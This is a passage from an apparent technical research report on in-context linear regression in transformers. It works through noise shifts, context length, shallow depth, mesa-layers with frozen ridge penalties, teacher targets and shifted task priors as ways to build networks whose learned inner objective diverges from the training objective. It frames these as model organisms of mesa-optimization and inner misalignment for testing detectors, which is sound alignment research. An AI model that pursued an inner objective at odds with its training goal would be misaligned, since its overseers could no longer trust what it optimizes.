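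The shift was too small for this result to count against the calculation above. Training at σ = 1 with τ² = 1 gives λ = 1, and with 40 examples the shrinkage formula predicts that this penalty adds 0.0006 per dimension to the error on clean contexts. On the same scale, Cheng's group counted any error below 0.5 as satisfactory, so a fixed penalty and an adaptive one would have looked alike.

Another result from Cheng and colleagues is a reason for caution about step 3. Least squares makes very large errors on noisy contexts when the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions, but they found that the transformer's accuracy kept improving there. So a network trained without noise doesn't necessarily behave like unpenalized least squares on noisy contexts, even if it does on clean ones. One possible reason is that a network with finitely many layers can't invert a nearly singular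 matrix exactly, which has much the same effect as a penalty.

*Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* analyses a simpler model, a single attention layer whose weights approximate ridge regression at σ = 0.1 in 50 dimensions. With 50 examples, the model falls further behind the best predictor as the test noise increases. Longer contexts and a higher attention temperature each close the gap. The temperature divides the attention scores, and raising it here shrinks the fitted weights.

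However, noise explains only a small part of that correction. If only the noise changes, the best temperature is about 1 + (σ² + d)/n. With n = d = 50, raising the noise variance from 0.01 to 1 increases the best temperature only from 2.00 to 2.02. The layer needs nearly the same correction without any shift, because one layer cannot compute the ridge solution.

### Networks that learn to estimate the noise

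This method fails mainly when the network learns to estimate the noise level from each context, which training on varied noise levels encourages and training at a single level does not. In *Transformers as Statisticians*, a network trained on a mixture of noise levels came close to the best ridge predictor for both σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, and with 20 examples it beat ridge with any single fixed penalty.

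The same work gives a construction that could do this. The transformer fits ridge regression with several penalties on one part of the context, checks each fit on the remaining examples, and predicts with the one that does best.

*Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* examines what smaller networks learn from mixed noise. It uses contexts of 20 examples in 10 dimensions, with τ² = 1 and a noise level σ that is constant within each sequence but varies between sequences. In the uniform condition, σ ranges from zero to a maximum, which the researchers varied up to 7. In the categorical condition, σ is chosen from {1, 3} or {1, 3, 5}. They trained linear transformers with 1 to 7 layers for 200,000 steps and kept the best of five runs. From each network's loss they subtracted the loss of ridge regression given the true noise level, so a score of zero means perfect adaptation.

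They compared three versions of the network:

- The full version trains complete attention matrices.
- The diagonal version allows only diagonal matrices. Four coefficients then describe each layer, one for each route by which inputs and labels can influence the next layer's inputs and labels.
- GD++ keeps two of the four. One transforms the inputs to even out their directions, and the other takes a gradient step on the labels.

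Their references were ridge regression with one constant noise estimate, ridge regression with a noise estimate computed separately for each context from the least-squares residuals, and a tuned version of the second method.

In the uniform condition, GD++ performed close to ridge with one constant noise estimate, and adding layers did not help. Its errors also varied with the noise level in the same way as that baseline's. The full and diagonal networks behaved similarly with two layers, but with three or more they did well across the whole range. With four layers they beat the per-context estimate whenever the maximum σ was 4 or more, and with five or more they matched or beat the tuned version. An iterative version of the per-context method needed about 100 gradient steps.

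The shrinkage formula indicates which constant penalty λ a GD++ network should learn. For τ² = 1, the error averaged over noise levels is lowest when λ equals the average noise variance. With levels {1, 3}, the variances are 1 and 9, so the best constant is 5. On 20 examples, that penalty gives an error of 0.072 at σ = 1, where 0.048 is possible, and 0.328 at σ = 3, where 0.310 is possible. A network with this penalty has the wrong one for every context in its training data. Even with no change at test time, its training loss is above the lowest that any rule could reach, although the network may still be the best that its architecture allows.

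The two flexible versions performed differently in the categorical condition. With noise levels {1, 3}, the full network had lower error than the diagonal one at those levels but higher error at levels absent from training. The researchers suggest that one network may have stopped in a bad local minimum, or that the two versions differ fundamentally on this problem. With {1, 3, 5}, the full network's error fluctuated more from level to level, and its overall loss was no better.

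### How rescaling adapts the penalty

Much of the adaptation comes from one coefficient that GD++ lacks, ω_yy. A layer in which only this coefficient is active multiplies every label by the same factor:

y_i ← (1 + ω_yy Σ_j y_j²) y_i.

If ω_yy is negative, the factor falls as the labels get larger. Noise makes labels larger on average, so predictions shrink more in noisier contexts, as they should under the shrinkage formula.

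With 20 examples in 10 dimensions, the squared labels sum to about 20 × (10 + 1) = 220 at σ = 1 and 20 × (10 + 9) = 380 at σ = 3. The ridge factors are 20/21 = 0.952 and 20/29 = 0.690. Setting ω_yy = −0.00125 gives factors of 0.725 and 0.525. These have the same ratio as the ridge factors, so an earlier layer can multiply both by 1.31 to match the ridge factors. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* proves a version of this for two noise levels and infinitely long contexts, using one layer for the gradient step and a second for the rescaling.

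Two noise levels are a special case because a straight line can pass through any two points. At σ = 5 the squares sum to about 700, and the same layers would shrink the solution to 0.16 of its size, whereas ridge would shrink it to 0.44. A network can therefore fit its training levels very well and be badly wrong beyond them. This could partly explain the full network's poor results at unseen levels, though the experiments did not test this.

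The sum of squares is also a crude gauge of noise, because a large w increases it too. The residuals of the least-squares fit are a better gauge. A second coefficient, ω_xy, together with a later gradient step, reduces the effective step size as these residuals grow. The procedure then stops short of a full fit on noisy contexts, which also acts like a larger penalty.

After training on mixed noise, a flexible network's penalty λ depends on the context rather than being fixed, so a noise shift within the training range produces little divergence from the test loss. A shift beyond that range may still produce some, but the direction of that divergence depends on how the network's noise estimate extrapolates, which the experimenter doesn't choose.

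### Context length as a hidden change of penalty

Changing the context length n can make a network's penalty wrong even if the noise stays the same. The best penalty is a constant λ if the inner objective sums the squared errors, but λ/n if it averages them. A network that learned the averaged form with a fixed penalty at one context length therefore uses the wrong penalty at any other length.

Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, work this out for a single linear attention layer. The layer averages over the examples and multiplies the result by a learned matrix Γ. After training on contexts of length N, with input covariance H, the best matrix is

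Γ = [((N + 1)/N) H + ((tr H + σ²/τ²)/N) I]⁻¹,

where tr H is the sum of H's diagonal entries. The training length N is now part of the weights.

For H = I, the matrix reduces to the number N/(N + d + 1 + σ²/τ²), which is 0.634 when d = 8, σ² = 0.25, τ² = 1 and N = 16. The best value for 4 examples is 0.302, so the layer overfits short contexts. Its error with 4 examples is 1.06 per dimension, compared with 0.70 for the best such layer and 1.00 for a rule that always predicts zero. For 64 examples the best value is 0.874, so the layer shrinks too much and has an error of 0.19, where 0.13 is possible.

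The direction of the mismatch depends on whether the layer divides its sum over the examples by their number. A layer that doesn't divide has a scale of M/25.25 on a context of length M, so it shrinks too much with 4 examples, and with 64 its fitted weights are about two and a half times too large. Anyone varying context length to create a mismatch has to know which form the network has.

The layer's error also depends on how the inputs are distributed. When the test contexts are much shorter than the training contexts, Wu and colleagues show that the layer can match the rate of the best ridge regression if the inputs vary equally in a small enough number of directions. If the variances of successive directions fall off as 1/i², the layer's excess error exceeds ridge's by a factor of order √(N/M). Training at every position in the sequence, as Garg's and Raventós's groups did, removes most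 of the mismatch in length, because the network is then trained on every length up to the maximum.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Representations*, appear to describe the same problem, but their result is different. They study a one-layer softmax transformer on functions built from m basis functions, with N labelled examples and noise of variance τ_f in each basis function (written τ in the paper). They prove that the network learns ridge regression with penalty mτ_f, but call Nτ_f the best penalty. By that standard, the network underfits when N is below m and overfits when N is above m.

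They use the same N in training and at test, so the length does not shift. The learned penalty is also the right one for the training loss. Noise in m basis functions, each with a weight of unit variance, gives the label an average noise variance of mτ_f. The benchmark of Yang and colleagues minimizes a different criterion, the expected error of refitting the given labels under fresh noise, so a gap between the model and this benchmark is not evidence that the model diverges from the outer objective.

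### Noise of a different shape

Heavy-tailed noise, such as the Laplace noise discussed earlier, changes the form of the ideal inner objective. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) calls a method non-robust if one observation can have an arbitrarily large effect on the estimate, and gives regression with Gaussian errors as the standard example. Ridge regression has the same weakness. In the earlier three-example context, each unit added to the third label moves both ridge weights by 0.25, however large the label becomes.

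The usual Bayesian remedy is to assume errors from Student's t distribution, which is bell-shaped with heavier tails. With ν degrees of freedom and scale c, the most probable v minimizes

(ν + 1) Σ_i log(1 + (y_i − v·x_i)²/(νc²)) + ‖v‖²/τ².

The sum is no longer quadratic. With ν = 3 and c = 1, a residual of 10 influences the fit 0.39 times as much as a residual of 1, whereas under squared error it has ten times as much influence. The most probable v can also differ from the posterior mean, the target of squared-error training. A network trained on such noise may therefore have an excellent prediction rule that does not minimize any simple formula.

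Training on Gaussian noise and introducing heavy tails only at test time is cleaner, because the inner objective stays known. But the test loss alone may not show the divergence between the inner and outer objectives. The expected squared error of ridge regression depends on independent, zero-mean noise only through its variance. If Student-t noise replaces Gaussian noise of the same finite variance, a network that computes ridge has the same average loss, and only the best achievable loss falls. The network's loss therefore has to be compared with the loss of the posterior mean for the new noise, which must be computed numerically.

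Cheng and her colleagues provide the most direct experimental evidence. They tested transformers on six kinds of label noise and estimated the highest noise level at which each network still performed about as well as it did without noise. This threshold was 0.45 for Gaussian noise but only 0.22 for salt-and-pepper noise, which occasionally adds one of two fixed values to a label. Under salt-and-pepper noise and noise proportional to the label, the transformer did worse than the baselines and worse than predicting zero. In a separate test, they corrupted between 1 and 16 examples per context with errors of magnitude 0.1 to 100, and the transformer was more stable than the baselines. The baselines were least squares, nearest neighbours and a simple average, so the result does not show that the network performs anything like a Student-t fit.

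The choice of robust reference also matters. *Beyond Least Squares* (2025), which applies transformers to corrupted signals from wearable devices, notes that standard robust losses such as Huber's (quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones) struggle with dense, asymmetric noise and clustered outliers. A network can also learn to discard outliers if training includes them, so an experiment that relies on outliers to create a divergence should keep them out of the training data. *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (2024) describes a training setup that includes them, replacing examples with dummy vectors with a probability of 50 or 90 per cent and computing no loss on those vectors.

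### Choosing the noise levels and the architecture

Training should use one fixed noise level. This is already common practice, and Aswadi and colleagues kept σ² at 0.25 in all their regression runs. Their sequences are long, however, with 64 pairs each. For a network trained at 0.25 and tested at 4, the excess error falls from 21 per cent with 16 examples to about 5 per cent with 64, so the comparison should be made at early positions.

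A restricted architecture gives further protection. In GD++, the labels cannot change the amount of shrinkage, but the model can still be accurate. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* proves that GD++ can approach the least-squares solution as fast as Newton's method, so a few layers may be enough. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* describes a stricter design in which the labels enter only through a built-in ridge step, so doubling the labels must double the predictions. The drawback of either restriction is that the designer fixes part of the inner objective instead of leaving all of it to training.

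The table gives the error per dimension for several shifts, with n = 16, τ² = 1 and XᵀX = nI.

| Training σ² | Test σ² | Error with the old penalty | Lowest possible error | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.061 | 0.059 | 3% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.243 | 0.200 | 21% |
| 0.25 | 16 | 0.970 | 0.500 | 94% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.080 | 0.059 | 36% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.0154 | 225% |

A larger shift makes the penalty more wrong, but it also takes the network further from its training data, where its behaviour is harder to predict. The residuals of a least-squares fit give a rough measure of that distance. With d = 8 and n = 16, their squares sum to 8σ² on average. For a network trained at σ² = 4, about one training context in 7,500 has a sum as low as the average at σ² = 0.25, or several thousand contexts over a run of 32 million. For a network trained at σ² = 0.25, a sum as high as the average at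 σ² = 4 effectively never occurs. Even a sum as high as the average at σ² = 1 occurs in only one context in 11,000, and the shift to σ² = 1 produces an excess of only 3 per cent. Training at high noise and testing at low noise is therefore the better choice, because it gives the largest relative gap for a comparatively mild departure from the training data.

A control can distinguish a wrong penalty from a general failure on unfamiliar inputs. It tests the network trained at σ² = 4 and τ² = 1 on contexts with σ² = 0.25 and τ² = 1/16, where the labels are a quarter of their usual size but the best penalty is still 4. If the network does badly there too, the change in scale contributes to the error, and the excess error at σ² = 0.25 and τ² = 1 is not good evidence about the network's penalty.

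## Changing the regularization through depth, built-in solvers and substitute targets

Changing the noise at test time makes the network's penalty wrong for the new data without changing the network. An experimenter can instead try to produce a network whose penalty is wrong for its own training distribution. In the baseline setting, where the best penalty is 0.25, this could be a network that fits its contexts with λ = 4. The experimenter could limit the network's capacity, build in a ridge solver with a fixed penalty, or train the network to imitate an estimator that has the wrong penalty.

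### Weight decay and the inner penalty

Most training software has a regularization setting called weight decay. It shrinks the network's parameters θ a little at every step, which is roughly the same as adding μ‖θ‖² to the training loss. The ridge term λ‖v‖² has the same form, but it applies to the weights v that the network fits to one context, so raising μ does not simply raise λ.

The connection can be very weak, as it is in the one-layer network. That network's predictions depend on a single step size η = pq, where p comes from the attention scores and q from the values. For a given η, the penalty μ(p² + q²) is smallest when p = q, where it equals 2μη. For d = 8, n = 16 and σ² = 0.25, moving η away from its best value of 0.0396 raises the training loss by 3,232 times the squared distance, so even a penalty with μ = 0.1 lowers η by less than 0.1 per cent.

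In a deeper network, weight decay could raise the ridge penalty, lower it or leave it unchanged. In the construction by Kang and colleagues, described earlier, every layer shrinks v by a small fraction a and takes a gradient step of size η, which leads to the ridge solution with penalty λ = a/η. If weight decay halves both a and η, the penalty stays the same and the network converges more slowly. The penalty rises if weight decay mainly reduces η and falls if it mainly reduces a.

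Weight decay has been shown to change which mechanisms a network uses. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) studies networks that can solve a task either from the context or from information memorized in their weights. In these networks, in-context learning appears and later fades. Applying weight decay only to the feed-forward layers made in-context learning last longer, but applying it only to the attention layers did not. Very strong regularization brought the fading back. In language models, *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) finds that weight decay lowers the rank of the attention matrices and affects the query-key matrices differently from the value-projection matrices. Neither result involves a ridge penalty, but weight decay could still matter when training tasks come from a finite list that the network might memorize.

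In experiments on λ, weight decay is best kept small and constant. Otherwise, two runs with different inner penalties may also differ in the mechanism that produces the penalty.

### Networks with too few layers

Akyürek and colleagues found that depth has a clearer effect. They trained transformers of different depths on noiseless problems in 8 dimensions, choosing the best width for each depth, and compared the predictions with those of standard methods on contexts with fewer than 8 examples. One gradient step matched the one-layer network best, although the fit was still poor. Ridge regression fitted networks with 2 to 4 layers best, and least squares fitted those with 8 or more. Varying the width produced a similar transition in 16 dimensions.

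Without noise, the best penalty for the training loss is zero, but the networks with 2 to 4 layers still regularize. The single linear attention layer analysed earlier also regularizes, with an apparent penalty that is still d + 1 (9 in eight dimensions) when σ² is zero.

A possible explanation is that a shallow network takes too few steps to reach the least-squares solution. Suppose each layer takes one gradient step on the squared error, starting from v = 0. In a direction where XᵀX has eigenvalue e, K steps recover a fraction 1 − (1 − ηe)^K of the least-squares solution, while ridge recovers e/(e + λ). Setting the two fractions equal gives the ridge penalty λ equivalent to K steps in that direction. In the three-example context worked by hand earlier, XᵀX has eigenvalue 3 along (1, 1) and eigenvalue 1 along (1, −1). With η = 0.25, the equivalent penalties are as follows.

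| Gradient steps | Equivalent λ along (1, 1) | Equivalent λ along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| 8 | below 0.001 | 0.11 |

More steps mean less regularization, which matches the order Akyürek's group observed. Trained transformers probably use a faster method than plain gradient descent, so the transitions need not occur at the number of layers that gradient descent would predict.

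The table also shows why depth is a poor way to control regularization. After two steps, the equivalent penalty is more than six times as large in one direction as in the other, so no single ridge objective describes the fit. "Closest to ridge" means only that ridge matched best among the candidates. Depth can also change only by whole layers, and an experimenter who wants λ = 4 has no formula for the depth needed.

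A more basic objection is that a shallow network, like the one-step autoregressive networks discussed earlier, may be minimizing the least-squares loss but stopping early. Its predictions alone can't distinguish this from minimizing a ridge objective, because early stopping and a ridge penalty shrink the solution in similar ways. Adding layers to the same construction would help. The predictions should approach the least-squares solution if the network was stopping early, or a ridge solution if every layer applies a penalty.

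### Nonlinear labels and a linear fit

Limited capacity can determine the form of the inner objective as well as its penalty. Mahankali and colleagues replaced the linear rule with a random nonlinear function f, so that the labels are y_i = f(x_i) + ε_i. They assumed that rotating the inputs does not change the distribution of f, and that f and −f are equally likely. A fully connected neural network of any depth and width satisfies both assumptions if the entries of its first and last layers are independent standard Gaussians.

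Their Theorem 3 shows that a single linear attention layer at the global minimum of the training loss still takes one gradient step on linear least squares. The proof follows the linear case but replaces the ridge solution with the best linear predictor for the context. The family of functions affects the step size but not the form of the rule.

The resulting error can be large. For example, if the labels are noiseless with y = (w·x)³, and w and the inputs are drawn from standard Gaussians, the layer's prediction approaches 3‖w‖²(w·x_q) as the context grows. This is the best linear approximation to the cube, but it leaves 40 per cent of the label variance unexplained even with unlimited examples, whereas a rule that fitted the cube directly would leave none.

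This is a real divergence from the outer objective on the training distribution by the standard set for the baseline, which compares the inner objective's minimizer with the best rule of any kind. It is also more robust than a wrong penalty, since longer contexts do not remove it. But the layer cannot represent a cubic fit and does as well as its architecture permits, so the experiment is closer to a model of incapacity than to a model of a network that could do better but optimizes a different objective. The theorem covers only one layer, and Mahankali's group leave deeper networks with nonlinear labels to future work.

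### A ridge solver inside one layer

Instead of waiting for training to produce a fitting rule, a designer can write the rule into the architecture. The mesa-layer, which von Oswald and colleagues proposed in their study of mesa-optimization in sequence prediction, is an attention layer that solves a regression problem exactly. Each attention head computes keys k_i, values z_i and a query q in the usual way. It then finds the matrix Φ that minimizes

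½ Σ_i ‖z_i − Φk_i‖² + ‖Φ‖²/(2λ_h),

where ‖Φ‖² is the sum of Φ's squared entries and λ_h is a positive number belonging to the head. The solution is

Φ = (Σ_i z_i k_iᵀ)(Σ_i k_i k_iᵀ + (1/λ_h) I)⁻¹.

The head applies Φ to the query and multiplies the result by an output matrix. If the keys are the inputs x_i, the values are the labels y_i and the query is x_q, the head performs ridge regression with penalty 1/λ_h. As λ_h goes to zero, the penalty grows without limit, and the layer turns into ordinary linear attention with a rescaled output.

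The layer doesn't need to invert a new matrix for every example. It starts with R = λ_h I and, for each key k, subtracts

R k kᵀ R / (1 + kᵀRk).

In the three-example context with a penalty of 1, R starts as the identity. The input (1, 0) halves R's first diagonal entry, and (0, 1) halves the second. After the input (1, 1), R has 3/8 on the diagonal and −1/8 elsewhere. Multiplying R by Xᵀy = (3, 0) gives (1.125, −0.375), the ridge solution found earlier.

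Von Oswald's group used the layer partly to test their theory about ordinary transformers. If deep transformers approximate a least-squares solver, a network with an exact solver should do at least as well. They built a two-layer network, with one softmax layer to pair neighbouring tokens and one mesa-layer to fit the pairs. It performed best of the models they tested on linear, partially observed and nonlinear sequences, though seven-layer transformers came close.

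In their design, the penalty 1/λ_h is a trained parameter, so the training loss can move it towards the best value. An experimenter who wants a mismatch can freeze it at 4. The network then contains an explicit optimizer with an explicit but wrong objective, and the experimenter doesn't have to infer the penalty from the network's predictions. However, freezing the penalty alone is not enough.

### How training can undo a frozen penalty

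Suppose that the penalty is frozen at ρ and that training multiplies every key and query by c. The prediction becomes

(Σ_i y_i c x_iᵀ)(c² Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ + ρI)⁻¹ c x_q = (Σ_i y_i x_iᵀ)(Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ + (ρ/c²) I)⁻¹ x_q.

The effective penalty is ρ/c². With ρ = 4, training can restore the best value of 0.25 by making the keys and queries four times as large (c = 4). With 16 examples, this would lower the expected loss, including the noise on the query's label, from 0.65 to 0.373. The network would then compute ridge regression with λ = 0.25, even though the frozen parameter ρ would still be 4.

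Freezing only the queries would not prevent this. If the keys alone grow by a factor of c, the effective penalty still becomes ρ/c² and the predictions shrink by a factor of c, which the values or the output matrix can correct. When the queries and keys use the same general matrix A, the penalty becomes ρ vᵀ(AᵀA)⁻¹v, so A can rescale it separately in each direction. Weight decay shrinks the key and query matrices, which raises the effective penalty, so in this architecture the outer regularization does influence the inner one.

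The output matrix can also compensate for a wrong penalty by rescaling the layer's output. Suppose the keys and queries are fixed, XᵀX = nI and ρ = 4. At n = 16 the layer multiplies the least-squares solution by 0.8, where 0.985 would be best, and an output gain of 1.23 corrects this. The same gain gives 0.82 at n = 8, where 0.970 is best, and 1.09 at n = 32, which is too high. The output matrix would therefore be able to compensate almost completely if the model were trained on a single context length, but only partly if it were trained on many.

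The safest design therefore fixes the keys and queries as the raw inputs, the values as the raw labels, and the output gain at one. Any trainable layer before the mesa-layer can rescale its inputs, and any after it can correct its output. But protecting the wrong penalty more securely means that less of the fitting rule comes from training, and a network with all of these fixed has nothing left to train.

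### Newer solver layers

*Switching Linear Attention* (2026) describes a family of sequence layers as test-time regression. The designer chooses a class of functions and an optimization algorithm, and the layer fits a function from keys to values while it reads the sequence. Ordinary linear attention fits a linear model crudely, and the DeltaNet layer fits one by stochastic gradient descent. Softmax attention fits a kernel smoother, which averages the values and gives more weight to those whose keys are similar to the query.

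This description is less informative than it may seem, because it makes an inner objective easy to find in almost any layer. A layer's objective concerns its own keys and values, while the inner objective of an in-context regression network concerns the network's predictions. The two coincide only if the surrounding layers pass the examples through unchanged.

von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, scaled the mesa-layer up to language models with a billion parameters. They replaced the one-example-at-a-time recursion with the conjugate gradient method, an iterative way of solving linear equations, and usually ran it for 30 steps. They also added gates that reduce the influence of older tokens. The penalty in their experiments is a positive diagonal matrix that does not change over the sequence.

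Von Oswald and colleagues found two kinds of attention head in almost every layer. In some, the regression problem became harder to solve numerically as the sequence grew, while in others its difficulty stayed low and constant. Training thus produced quite different inner problems for the same solver design. In their description, the test-time objectives are discovered through the training loss, but the optimizers are not. This separation is convenient for studying inner objectives, but freezing the penalty fixes only one part of the objective, and training still determines the rest.

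A designer can also create a mismatch through the gates. In standard in-context regression all examples are equally informative, so the best rule weights them equally. If the gate is fixed so that each new example reduces the weight of the older ones by 10 per cent, a long context is worth only about 19 equally weighted examples. Unlike the error from a wrong ridge penalty, this error remains as the context grows. Training might still compensate by making later keys and values smaller, if the network has information about position.

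In MesaNet, the number of conjugate gradient steps can vary while the objective stays fixed. With no steps, the layer reduces to gated linear attention. Cutting the steps uniformly at test time hurt predictions mostly at later tokens. A stopping rule that adapted to each problem performed as well as the full 30 steps while using about 9 on average. An experimenter can vary the number of steps as a control for the early-stopping problem in shallow networks. If more steps improve the predictions, the solver had not fully optimized its objective, and if they make no difference, the remaining error comes from the objective itself.

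Peng, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Gated KalmaNet*, changed the penalty for numerical reasons. Their layer also solves a ridge problem, but it sets the penalty to

λ_t = a‖H_t‖_F,

where H_t is the weighted sum of k_i k_iᵀ so far, ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and a is a constant. This guarantees that the largest eigenvalue of the regularized matrix is at most (a + 1)/a times the smallest, which limits rounding errors in low-precision arithmetic. They report that an earlier layer kept its penalty above 0.25 and still had ratios as high as 500.

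Their rule happens to prevent the model from changing the regularization by scaling its keys, because multiplying the keys by c multiplies both H_t and the penalty by c². Its drawback for regression experiments is that a fixed output gain can cancel the shrinkage at every context length if XᵀX = nI and no examples are forgotten. The penalty is then a·n·√d, which grows in proportion to the context length n, so the layer multiplies the least-squares solution by 1/(1 + a√d) whatever the length. With d = 8 and a = 0.1, this factor is 0.78, and an output gain of 1.28 would cancel it.

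A better rule for this purpose would multiply a fixed ρ by the average squared entry of the keys. That also cancels key scaling, but keeps the penalty close to ρ for standard Gaussian inputs at any context length. Scaling each key to length one, as Peng and colleagues do in their full architecture, would be less suitable because the inputs (1, 1) and (2, 2) would get the same key even though the second has twice the noiseless label.

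### Training on an estimator's answers

The third method changes the training targets and keeps the architecture the same. For each context and query, a program computes the prediction of a chosen estimator, the teacher, and the network trains on that number instead of the true label. The teacher could be ridge regression with λ = 4, or a robust estimator that ignores outliers, so this method offers the widest choice of inner objectives. Success is also easy to check, because the context and query fully determine the teacher's prediction. The lowest possible training loss is therefore zero, whereas training on true labels leaves some unavoidable error.

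*In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) trained a small two-layer transformer this way, with the least-squares prediction as the target. Each context had 50 examples from a line with random intercept and slope, with noise variance 0.04. The network used linear attention followed by layer normalization, which divides a token by the standard deviation of its entries. Hagiwara first showed by construction that layer normalization can perform the division needed to compute the closed-form slope.

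Across ten training runs, the average squared difference from the teacher ranged from 0.00006 to 0.003. In two of the runs, the quantity used in the normalization correlated above 0.95 with the one the construction calls for, which suggests that those networks had learned something like the closed form. Detailed analysis of the most accurate run showed that its output almost exactly matched the least-squares formula. Penalizing the absolute size of the output weights made the network easier to analyse, but Hagiwara notes that the penalty may bias the predictions.

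This experiment provides little evidence of a mismatch because it cannot distinguish a network that learned least squares from one that learned the Bayes-optimal rule. The intercept and slope both have variance 1, so the best ridge penalty for the true labels is 0.04. With 50 examples, the squared difference between that ridge rule and least squares is only about 0.0000013, less than a fortieth of the best network's error. Hagiwara was asking whether training finds a closed-form solution, a question this difference doesn't affect, and left training on true labels to future work.

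A teacher with λ = 4 would be far easier to distinguish from the best predictor. In the baseline setting with 16 examples, the mean squared difference between their predictions is 0.28. A network that matched the teacher to within 0.01 would clearly have the wrong penalty.

Some substitute targets create no mismatch. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) requires the network to output the hidden weight vector w instead of a query's label. Under squared error, the best answer is the posterior mean of w, which for Gaussian data is the same ridge solution as before. *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026) uses the same task, with each reasoning step acting as one iteration of an optimizer. Heavy-ball acceleration adds momentum to gradient descent, which changes how quickly the network approaches the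 solution but not the solution itself.

### Whether a teacher creates a mismatch at all

The objection to the teacher method is that it replaces the outer objective. The training loss is now the squared distance to the teacher's answer, and ridge regression with λ = 4 minimizes that loss perfectly, so the inner and outer objectives agree as they did in the baseline. For someone who wanted accurate labels, the mistake is the choice of training loss, which Hubinger and colleagues would call a failure of outer alignment.

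Mixing the two kinds of target doesn't avoid the objection, because the network's blended rule still comes from a blended loss. If half the training sequences have the teacher's answer and half have the true label, and the network can't tell them apart, the best prediction is the average of the two fits. This average resembles ridge regression with a penalty of 1.9 for 16 examples and 1.8 for 8.

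The objection is correct about a network at the end of teacher training, but there are two replies. The first is that such a network is still useful for testing detectors, however its penalty arose, because we know its fitting rule and that rule differs from the one σ² and τ² imply.

The second reply is to add another stage of training on true labels. The outer objective is then the ordinary prediction loss, and the network enters the stage with an inner objective whose solution does not minimize that loss. If the wrong penalty persists, the inner objective is mismatched with the loss on which the network was most recently trained. If the penalty disappears, the experiment still measures how long such a mismatch lasts.

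### Survival under further training

| Method | Control over the inner objective | Origin of the mismatch | Expected effect of more training on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few layers | Coarse, and different in each direction | Learned, within limits set by the architecture | Little change while the depth stays the same |
| Mesa-layer with a frozen penalty | Exact, if the scales of keys, queries and outputs are also fixed | Installed by the designer | None while everything stays frozen, but rescaling if anything is free |
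| Teacher's answers | Any estimator that the network can imitate | Learned from a different training loss | Gradual return to the best penalty |

Whether the mismatch has to be learned depends on what the network is for, which is discussed in the final judgement on model organisms. The mismatch seems least likely to survive further training if it was created with the teacher method, because a network with enough capacity to imitate λ = 4 can usually learn λ = 0.25 as well.

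The second stage puts less pressure on the network to change when its contexts are longer. With 16 examples, the penalty of 4 adds 0.28 to the expected loss. With 64 examples it adds only 0.024, since a long context largely overrides the penalty. If the second stage used only long contexts, most of the extra loss from the wrong penalty would therefore not appear in training, and the experimenter could look for it afterwards on short contexts. These would lie outside the second stage's distribution, although the network would have seen contexts of that length in the first stage.

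*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* finds that language models pretrained with more weight decay adapt better to later fine-tuning. If the same is true of small regression networks, strong weight decay during the teacher stage would make the planted penalty easier to remove. The experiment should repeat the teacher stage at two or more levels of weight decay, continue training each network on true labels, and record the best-fitting ridge penalty at regular intervals. A control network trained on true labels from the start would show how much the best-fitting penalty varies when none has been planted.

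## Changing the distribution of training tasks

The noise level and the depth of a network mainly affect how strongly its inner objective shrinks the fitted weights. The task prior also determines what the weights shrink towards, because the penalty comes from the logarithm of the prior's density. An experimenter can move the centre of the prior, replace it with a finite list of tasks, leave out part of the task space or give the prior heavier tails. For each choice, we can calculate the best predictor for the training tasks, at least numerically, but trained networks do not always learn it.

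### A prior centred away from zero

Suppose that the training tasks have mean μ instead of zero and still have variance τ² in every coordinate. By the general formula for Gaussian priors given earlier, the best inner objective is then

Σ_i (y_i − v·x_i)² + λ‖v − μ‖²,

with λ = σ²/τ² as before. Its minimizer solves (XᵀX + λI)v = Xᵀy + λμ. If XᵀX = nI, the minimizer is a weighted average of the least-squares solution v_LS and μ:

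v = (n/(n + λ)) v_LS + (λ/(n + λ)) μ.

When λ = 4, μ has a weight of one half with 4 context examples and one fifth with 16.

The three-example context worked by hand earlier shows the same effect when the inputs are uneven. With λ = 1 and μ = (1, 1), the equations become

3a + b = 4 and a + 3b = 1,

and the solution moves from (1.125, −0.375) to (1.375, −0.125), a shift of a quarter of μ. With μ = (1, −1) the solution is (1.625, −0.875), a shift of half of μ, because the three inputs cover that direction less well.

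Now test the network on tasks centred on zero with the same variance. The wrong centre adds a term to the shrinkage formula, and the expected squared error in coordinate j becomes

(λ/(n + λ))²(τ² + μ_j²) + (n/(n + λ))²σ²/n.

Ordinary ridge regression, which is the best rule for these test tasks, has the same error without μ_j². Summed over the coordinates, the wrong centre adds

λ²‖μ‖²/(n + λ)².

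For λ = 4, the excess error is ‖μ‖²/4 with 4 examples, ‖μ‖²/25 with 16 and ‖μ‖²/289 with 64. In long contexts it falls as 1/n², while the lowest possible error falls as 1/n, so the mismatch has to be measured on short contexts. The excess in coordinate j, as a fraction of the lowest possible error, is the weight on μ times μ_j²/τ².

At the baseline setting of λ = 0.25, the weight on μ with 16 examples is 0.015. Moving every coordinate of the centre by 1 raises the error by 1.5 per cent, and moving it by 10 raises the error by 154 per cent. But a move of 10 also makes the training labels about ten times as large as the test labels, so the network may fail for reasons unrelated to its inner objective. A milder choice is σ² = 4, τ² = 1 and a centre of 2 in every coordinate. The excess error is then 80 per cent with 16 examples, and in eight dimensions the training labels are about twice as large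 as the test labels.

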